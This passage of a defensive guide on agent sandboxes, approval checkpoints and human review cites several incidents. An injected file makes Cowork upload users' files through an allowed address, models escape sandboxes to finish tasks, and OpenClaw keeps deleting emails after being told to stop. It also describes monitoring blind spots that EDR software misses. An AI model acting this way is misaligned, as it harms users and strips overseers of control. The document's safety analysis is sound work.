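The companies also disagree about which parts of an agent belong inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. Claude Code's file-editing tools and any add-on tools work outside it, under the permission system. Anthropic therefore advises users to put the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the sandbox for unattended work.

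Microsoft instead moved the software that runs the agent loop out of the sandbox, so that code written by the model can't read or alter the controls on it. Anthropic's Cowork originally ran the loop inside its virtual machine, but the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that the agent could still respond and help fix the fault. It says this reduced security only slightly, because commands still run inside the virtual machine. Either arrangement can work, provided that the agent can't change the limits and every tool that can do damage is subject to one.

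A team also has to decide what happens when the sandbox fails. According to the May 2026 documentation, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, but administrators can make it refuse to run them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires refusal, though Cowork's start-up problem shows that this can stop people from working. Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user approves, so the sandbox's protection depends on the user's decision unless an administrator disables these retries.

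### What a working sandbox still lets through

If the research data had been in the project folder, the mistaken deletion would have succeeded, just as Gupta lost files inside the one folder that Gemini CLI was allowed to use. Cowork can reduce the risk by making a folder read-only, or by allowing reading and writing but not deletion. But an agent with write access can still overwrite a file with the wrong content, and only a snapshot or another copy could restore the old version.

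The same gap exists for live systems. Azure SRE Agent was once assigned to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead instead of stopping. It had misread the state of the system, but it had every permission it needed. Any rule about files, addresses or credentials that stopped it would also have stopped the correct shutdowns. McKerchar points out more generally that a sandbox does not protect against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its work.

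An allowlist can also permit much more than intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

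Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. A code-hosting site, for example, lets people publish files as well as download them. As a fix, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the credential issued to that session. An allowlist would likewise have stopped the screenshot upload only if nobody had approved the text-recognition service for another purpose.

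Another weakness of the proxy that comes with Claude Code's sandbox is that it relies on the hostname a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list. Organisations that need a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts and checks the traffic, though this is more complicated to set up. The basic proxy is a better safeguard against accidents than against attacks, because an agent that uploads a file by mistake has no reason to disguise the destination.

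Anthropic built the failed proxy itself. It says that across its three products, the standard components, such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, held up, while the parts it had built around them had flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of another such flaw. Claude Code processed settings in a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded project could run code without the user's consent. Claude Code now processes those settings only after the user has agreed.

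Standard components may be safer, because attackers and researchers have tested them for many years. But a team still has to write some parts itself, because a standard hypervisor can't determine which customer account should receive an upload or which branch an agent may change. Anthropic's fix for the allowlist was another custom proxy. It makes sense to keep these custom parts small and focus most of the testing on them.

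Building a sandbox from standard parts doesn't guarantee safety either. Anthropic has observed its models escaping a sandbox to finish a task. Microsoft found that an action its controls blocked in one tool was still possible through another, and has since fixed this. A sandbox can also fail because someone configured it wrongly.

### What the SOC can no longer observe

Strong isolation makes an agent harder for the security team to monitor. Many organisations install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on every computer. It records which programs run, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and it alerts the SOC when a pattern looks like an attack. But EDR software on the host can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why they couldn't follow what the agent did. Their EDR software showed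 the whole virtual machine as a single opaque process.

Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. If an injected instruction set off an attack inside the machine, the SOC might learn of it only after the damage was done. McKerchar lists containers and short-lived virtual machines among the common blind spots. He recommends sending records from every computer that runs an agent to the same SIEM as the organisation's other logs, so that analysts can connect an agent's suspicious action with related events elsewhere.

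How much the SOC loses depends on the cause of the harm. EDR software is good at recognising signs of an attack, such as unfamiliar programs and attempts to read stored passwords, but poor at recognising honest mistakes. McKerchar gives the example of an agent that deletes the wrong folder with an ordinary command, which looks normal because nothing about it is malicious. In the research-data case, the virtual machine would have protected the folder. Without the virtual machine, EDR software would probably have raised no alert.

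Windows offers a possible compromise that keeps the agent visible, but behind a weaker boundary than a virtual machine provides. If an agent runs in its own session under its own account, the system can attribute everything it does to that account and separate it from the user's activity, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*. Microsoft says developers can also tag the processes an agent starts, and that its security software can supply information about them.

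The network proxy can fill part of the gap, because all the agent's outside traffic passes through it and it can log every request. The log would have shown the attempt to contact the text-recognition service. It would have been much less useful in the Cowork case, because the upload went to an approved address and looked like any other authorised request. To spot the problem, an analyst would have needed to know which account the files were supposed to reach.

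## Deciding which actions run freely, which can be undone and which wait for a person

Even a well-built sandbox has to let the agent do its job, and some jobs involve deleting files, changing live systems or sending messages. If every such action needed approval, approval fatigue would soon set in, so the team has to decide in advance which actions can go ahead and which must wait.

The agent shouldn't decide which of its actions run freely and which wait for a person. If it has mistaken a live database for a test copy, it will also conclude that deleting the database is harmless. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also say that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should classify actions by potential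 impact, likelihood and reversibility.

### Sorting an agent's actions

The agencies don't explain how to turn those ratings into a decision. One workable procedure is to ask three questions about each action in the inventory, in order, and stop at the first yes.

1. Would it be wrong for this agent to do this even with someone's approval? If so, the agent never does it.
2. Does the action only read, or change only things inside a disposable sandbox? If so, it runs.
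3. Can the team restore the earlier state, by a method it has tested, before anyone else relies on the change? If so, the action runs after the system has saved a snapshot, a copy of the state before the change.

Everything else waits for a person, including any action nobody thought of when writing the inventory. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The table applies the procedure to eight actions.

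| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs or read source code | Runs | Nothing changes |
| Run tests in a throwaway container | Runs | The team deletes the container afterwards |
| Edit files or install a package in the project folder | Runs with a snapshot | The team can restore the folder |
| Change the structure of a staging database | Runs with a snapshot | No customer uses it, and the agent's credential doesn't work on the live one |
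| Delete branches on the team's server | Waits | Colleagues share them, and some may have no other copy |
| Change live customer records | Waits | Restoring an old copy would also erase customers' newer orders |
| Email a customer or publish a file | Waits | Nobody can take it back |
| Change its own permissions or sandbox settings | Never | The change could remove every other limit |

Some of these answers depend on the sandbox. Reading is harmless only if the agent can't send what it reads to an outside address. The staging database belongs in the snapshot group only if the credential gives access to staging alone, which was not the case at PocketOS.

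Guidance differs on whether an agent may delete audit logs, the records of who did what on a system. The agencies would hold such a request until a person has reviewed and approved it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), a study of when agents should ask for approval, lists destroying audit evidence among the actions to refuse whatever the user wants. The stricter rule causes little inconvenience here, because a scheduled program can delete old logs when an organisation needs to, and an agent that has made a mistake shouldn't be able to erase the record of it.

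*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets agents read freely but requires one reviewer for even a low-risk change. Payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can involve several reviewers. This is more cautious than letting reversible changes run without approval. It makes sense where an agent acts on cloud services that the team can't easily restore, but it produces many more approval requests.

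The same kind of action can also need different treatment at different times. AWS recommends combining fixed facts about an action, such as what it does and to which resource, with conditions at the time of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and any recent anomalies. An agent that normally deletes two or three files at a time should have to wait for a person's approval if it tries to delete 4,000.

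AWS also advises against leaving this classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could cause the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final classification.

### Making an action reversible

Reversible execution has four steps. Suppose an agent has to rename a function throughout a software project. The software around the agent first makes a working copy of the project, leaving the original untouched. It then takes a snapshot of the copy and lets the agent make its changes. Next, it compares the result with the snapshot and lists every file the agent added, changed or deleted. Finally, the team either applies the changes to the real project or discards them and restores the snapshot.

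Comparing the two versions shows what the agent did, even if the agent's own account is wrong. If the agent was supposed to rename one function but the comparison shows 300 deleted files, a simple rule can stop the release, whatever caused the deletions.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that automates part of this process. Its design is based on database transactions, in which a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. Rules sort each command into three classes. Safe commands, such as listing files, run immediately. Destructive ones, such as erasing the whole disk, never run. For uncertain ones, such as installing a package, the sandbox copies the workspace, runs the command and checks its exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. If the code indicates failure, the sandbox restores the copy;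 otherwise, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

Yan tested the sandbox on ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with errors or destructive commands, in a Python project of about 250 megabytes. There were 20 attempts in each of four categories. The sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and rolled back all 20 failed changes. It also ran all 20 safe commands and kept all 20 valid changes. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds on average instead of 4.69, a delay of about 1.8 seconds, most of it spent copying the workspace. (Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but on these times it is about 39%.)

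These results are too narrow to show how well the method would protect a real project. If rollback failed one time in ten, there would still be about a 12% chance of all 20 attempts succeeding. The language model had only about 26 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas commercial agents run on models thousands of times larger. And although the method blocked every command on a list of forbidden commands, that doesn't show that the list includes every dangerous command.

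More seriously, the sandbox rolls back only when a command reports failure. Many misreadings lead to commands that run without error, as Gemini CLI's did when it overwrote Gupta's files one after another. Yan's sandbox would have kept each of those changes and discarded the snapshot that could have reversed it. Comparing the folder before and after would have revealed the missing files. A team should therefore keep the snapshot until the difference has been reviewed by a person, or at least by an automatic check.

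The snapshot also has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups that PocketOS and Grigorev lost, and it has to include everything the action changes. A copy of the project folder won't restore a database that the command also alters on another machine.

A team can limit the damage from a bad change to many live servers by releasing it in stages. The agent changes one server, and monitoring software checks for a while that the server still works before the change goes to the others. A wrong setting then takes down one server instead of 50. Staging catches errors that show up quickly, but a change that silently corrupts data can pass the check and spread to every server.

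### What a snapshot can't bring back

A snapshot restores only what the team controls. Yan acknowledges that nobody can "un-send" a web request by restoring files. If an agent has sent an email, restoring its computer would delete the record that it did so, but the recipient would still have the email.

The team can cancel some effects outside the sandbox with a second action, which engineers call a compensating transaction. For example, if an agent starts a machine at a cloud provider and a later step fails, the software can tell the provider to shut the machine down. Yan proposes that future sandboxes should have a reversing request for every outside request they permit.

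But many actions can't be fully undone. A correction sent after a mistaken email doesn't make the recipient forget the original. If an agent publishes a file containing a password, the team can remove the file and change the password, but it can't know who downloaded the file in the meantime or make the rest of its contents private again. Deleting a cloud machine may undo its creation, but creating a new machine doesn't restore the data on a deleted one.

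A delay can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. The agent's tool can hold an email in an outbox for ten minutes before sending it, or move a deleted file to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. During that time, anyone who notices an error can undo the action. The delay helps only if someone has a reason to look, and it doesn't suit messages that have to go out immediately.

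### When asking is worth the cost

A checkpoint saves money only when an action is wrong and the reviewer notices. This gives a simple rule:

**Ask when p × c × H is greater than the cost of review plus delay**

As in the estimate of expected loss, p is the chance of an error and c is the chance that the reviewer catches it. H is the harm if this action runs. Suppose p is 0.5%, H is $20,000, and each review costs $20 in the reviewer's time and the agent's delay. If the reviewer catches half of all errors, a review is worth 0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $50, so the team should ask for approval. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten, the review is worth $10, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%.

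By the same rule, reversible actions can usually run without a reviewer. If a snapshot reduces the harm from $20,000 to $500, a review that catches half the errors is worth only $1.25.

However, approval fatigue lowers the catch rate, c, as requests increase. Suppose a team reviews 2,000 risky actions a year and catches half of the errors, then adds 8,000 harmless actions to the queue to be safe. If this lowers the catch rate to 10%, each of the original reviews is worth $40 less, a total loss of $80,000. The 8,000 extra reviews also cost $160,000 and catch nothing. A new checkpoint can therefore make an agent more dangerous as well as slower, so a team should measure c instead of assuming that reviewers will notice errors.

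A reviewer can approve a routine operation once so that later matching requests run without another review. AWS accepts such standing approvals if each covers a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and if the team can audit and revoke it. For high-risk operations, AWS would either forbid standing approvals or require the reviewer to renew them regularly. It rejects approvals that cover every future operation of a given type, because these remove human judgement from all of them. In the branch case, permission to delete one named branch after each release would be reasonable, but permission to "delete branches" would have allowed the mistaken deletion.

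Like the estimate of expected loss, the rule works with averages and can undervalue protection against a rare disaster. An action that could cause a loss the company wouldn't survive should wait for a person, whatever the formula's result.

### SAFETY SENTRY: choosing between running, asking and refusing

Fixed rules treat all actions of the same type alike, but the chance of error varies by request. Deleting a file the user has just named is much safer than deleting "the old one" when three files fit the description. Many guard models, which check an agent's actions before they run, judge each action only as safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues argue that this fails to separate actions that are harmful in themselves from actions that may be fine if the user confirms them.

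Their system, SAFETY SENTRY, is a small language model that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. Before each action runs, the model receives the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and, where available, a note about the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples labelled according to 14 patterns. Five of these call for a question to the user:

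- an essential detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment
- it's unclear whether the person asking has the authority
- the action is irreversible and has a high impact
- the target could be any of several things
- the action relies on a state that nobody has checked

These patterns match several misreadings behind real incidents. "Cancel my job" had an ambiguous target, and Azure SRE Agent shut down machines without finishing its checks on their state. Under the rule for asking, most of the patterns signal a higher chance of error, while an irreversible, high-impact action means an error would do more harm.

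The model gives each of the three decisions a probability: p<sub>E</sub> for executing, p<sub>A</sub> for asking and p<sub>R</sub> for refusing. If refusing is the most likely, the system refuses. Otherwise, it calculates

**q = p<sub>E</sub> / (p<sub>E</sub> + p<sub>A</sub>)**

and runs the action only if q reaches a threshold set by the team. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing. Then q is 0.625. With a threshold of 0.68, the system asks the user, but with a threshold of 0.5 it runs the action. A team can therefore make the system more cautious without retraining it. The thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer support system.

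Chen and colleagues tested SAFETY SENTRY and 18 other models on 1,436 actions. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have run the action | Ran the action when it should have asked | Refused when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
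| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 interrupted the user least, but it ran more than half of the actions it should have asked about. SAFETY SENTRY kept both errors low and took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself.

The comparison favours SAFETY SENTRY, however, because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled the same way as the test, while the other models had only a written prompt. Two language models supplied the first labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. People agreed with the final labels 92% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion. On an email service that the training data left out, SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy fell to 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and it asked needlessly in 16.5% of the cases where it should have run the action.

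About a third of the actions in the test also called for a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which only ten need a question. At the error rates in the table, SAFETY SENTRY would ask roughly 50 needless questions and at most ten necessary ones. That is still much better than asking about all 1,000 actions, but the reviewer would have to pick out one real problem from about every six requests.

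SAFETY SENTRY can also misread information. In a test of 100 examples that depended on the note about the user's preferences, its accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when Chen and colleagues made the notes contradictory or out of date. The share of actions it ran when it should have asked first rose from 5.7% to 12%. Given AWS's warning about language models that read untrusted text, it is sensible to let such a model add requests for approval but not remove them. Fixed rules would still hold every production deletion for approval, and the model could also hold a file edit that the rules would allow.

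### Why the checkpoint has to be outside the model

Many users create a checkpoint by telling the agent to ask before acting. This can fail, as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other services. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

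The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the processes.

According to Yue, her inbox was too large for the agent's context. OpenClaw therefore used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the context with a shorter summary, and the summary left out her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never filled the context. That trial gave her confidence in the safeguard without testing whether her instruction would remain after compaction.

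Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule. The agent also said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", so she may have been able to recover some of them.

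The agent then saved the rule in its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in that file survives compaction. This fixes the cause of the error, but the safeguard is still text that the model has to read, interpret correctly and obey. The six agencies warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to reach a goal.

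Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". If they were right, software outside the model could have halted the agent had she sent only that word, but it passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary text. An emergency stop has to work for users who are panicking and don't know the exact command.

An enforced checkpoint would have worked regardless of what the agent remembered. For example, Yue could have given OpenClaw a credential that let it read her email but not change it. The agent would still have lost her instruction, but its delete commands would have failed.

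If the agent also has to carry out approved deletions, software outside the model must hold each one until a person approves it. AWS describes how to do this with Step Functions, its service for running a series of tasks. When the agent requests a risky action, the workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate approval application shows the request to a reviewer, and the workflow continues only when the application returns the token with the reviewer's approval. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so the agent can't approve its own request.

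Approval should apply only to the exact command and its targets, so that an agent with permission to delete one folder can't use it to delete another. Every other way to get the same result needs the same approval. Requiring approval for the email tool's delete function achieves little if the agent can also delete messages from the command line, as OpenClaw did.

### When nobody answers

Reviewers sleep, take holidays and miss notifications, so each request needs a time limit. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, and normally blocking the action if nobody responds. In its automatic mode, the Patriot system instead went ahead unless an operator stopped it.

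Blocking an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. An agent that takes a service offline for an upgrade, then waits overnight for permission to finish, leaves the service unavailable until morning. It is safer to request approval for the whole sequence before the first step that affects anyone. Blocking a response to a security intrusion can also give the intruder more time, so the team has to choose the default for those actions separately.

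Waiting for approval can also leave an agent acting on outdated information. If an agent asks on Friday to delete 12 unused branches and the user agrees on Monday, a colleague may have started using one of them over the weekend. The software should check whether the targets have changed before it runs the command, and ask again if they have.

On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent can continue with other work while an approval is pending. Developers have to run the wait in the background, because the session ends after 15 minutes if waiting stops the agent from answering the service's regular health checks. AWS also recommends logging who decided, when, and whether the request had to go to someone else. A team can use these records to check whether unanswered requests are rare or whether it is sending reviewers more requests than they can handle.

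### What the law and official guidance require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. OpenClaw's response to Yue's messages would fall well short of that standard, although the rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an email assistant isn't normally one of them.

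Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it could be enough for someone to monitor the system if they have the power and time to intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law in areas such as policing and border control.

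These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

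Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A journal article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises this approach because awareness is hard to enforce and the Act doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. The criticism applies to approval requests, since telling reviewers about automation bias won't restore a catch rate that has collapsed because the system asks too often.

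The six agencies' guidance is advice, not law, but it is more specific about agents. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend approval before any high-impact action, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for an agent's errors.

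Advice to require approval for all outgoing traffic would overwhelm reviewers if taken literally, since a single software build can contact dozens of addresses. An allowlist can serve the same purpose. A person approves the destinations beforehand, and only requests to new ones wait for approval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to expand an agent's access and autonomy in phases as they evaluate its performance. That would rule out much of what companies already do with agents, including work on production databases. The agencies set no error rate for granting an agent more autonomy, so each organisation must choose its own.

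## Making human review catch errors

A checkpoint is worth having only if the reviewer catches enough wrong actions before they run. The companies that make agents can easily count how often users approve requests, but they can't tell from that count how many errors the users catch.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

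If most requests are harmless, even an excellent reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only those five has an approval rate of 99.5%, half a percentage point lower than someone who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate has rejected 30 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none of them.

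Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people evidently object when they are shown something they can form an opinion about. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

The settings users choose are more worrying. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer.

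### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous requests by planting them in a coding study, so that it knew which requests were dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for the study, which used a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

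The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These catch rates are low enough to change which actions are worth reviewing. In the earlier example of a possible $20,000 error, a $20 review broke even at a catch rate of 20%. At 13.6%, each review would be worth only $13.60, and at 5%, only $5. But if the error would cost $200,000, a review with a 13.6% catch rate would be worth $136. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

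It's hard to tell from this study whether the catch rate would be higher or lower in ordinary work. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete their own company's database. The testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study could do real damage. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a misreading often produces a command that looks sensible, as Grigorev found when he let Terraform destroy his course platform.

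The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command late in a session, or whether its timing was random. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default for most individual and team users, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people do badly at this task. Independent researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the exact figures.

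### Why attentive people still miss errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the main findings from psychological research on supervising machines, which long predates language models. People monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable (complacency), and they tend to defer to its recommendations instead of seeking their own evidence (automation bias). An approval request invites such deference, because the agent has already decided that the command makes sense.

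Complacent reviewers need a reason to check the agent's work, but correcting automation bias takes evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recall Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in well. For instance, a programmer who approves commands all day may gradually lose the skill to spot a wrong one.

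Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when approval requests are frequent and errors are rare. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. In visual search tasks, such as screening baggage for weapons, people miss a target more often when targets seldom appear. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has learned to expect the next one to be harmless too. As an agent improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

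### What happens when people supervise agents

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

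The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer who feels certain about an approval is therefore not much safer than one who has doubts.

In 65 of the 71 failed tasks, the participant did more than the required check, but often the extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 tasks, the participant did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In another five, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

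The order of the tasks may have affected how complacent participants were. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust, though the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

People without technical training did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6%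 of the unrequested ones.

That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's study. Part of the gap may be because out-of-bounds actions were more common in the simulated day, where they made up more than a third of all actions, compared with one request per session for Anthropic's testers. The simulated requests also described each action in plain language, and the whole day took only a few minutes. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

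Surveys suggest that developers review requests less carefully than they think, or at least that careful review isn't enough. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the tool stops being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

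Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is too small to rule out chance. A company could be making a mistake if it trusts developers to catch bad commands because they are good at reviewing code. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

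Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%). The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. A survey can't establish a cause, but this one supports the criticism that the EU's rule on human oversight relies too much on reviewers' awareness of automation bias.

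### How a reviewer inherits a false belief

A reviewer can't catch an agent's misreading just by reading its request more carefully, because the request describes the situation as the agent understands it. For example, if an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, it will ask for permission to "delete the test database". That looks harmless, so the reviewer may approve it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza with side dishes. The participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed this, although the cart, visible in the browser, held only two.

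Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, which looked like any other number in the final answer. Only three of the six participants noticed.

In a second study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps after misreading a fact.

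The researchers then built the list of requirements into a more polished display and tested it on 12 new people. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if the answer was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly, not meaningfully different from the 73% with the ordinary log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

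The display's design helps explain this. Its ticks followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Presenting the agent's false belief more clearly can make it more convincing to reviewers.

### What an approval request must show

Most approval prompts in commercial products show the reviewer only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission. Previews of what an action would change contain much more information, but products mainly show them for file edits.

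Even an expert can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them, and users who had switched to automatic approval contributed to 80.

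To be useful, an approval request must let the reviewer check what the agent believes against the facts. The table applies this to Anthropic's branch case, with invented details.

| What the request shows | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | The full delete command, with the contents of any script it runs | A command that does more than the agent's summary suggests |
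| The resolved target and its owner | 14 branches on the team's server, listed by name, nine of them created by colleagues | The wrong scope or the wrong target |
| The evidence in its original form | The user's words, "clean up old branches", beside the server's own record of when each branch last changed | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |
| What nobody can undo | Three of the branches have no other copy | Harm that the agent has underestimated |
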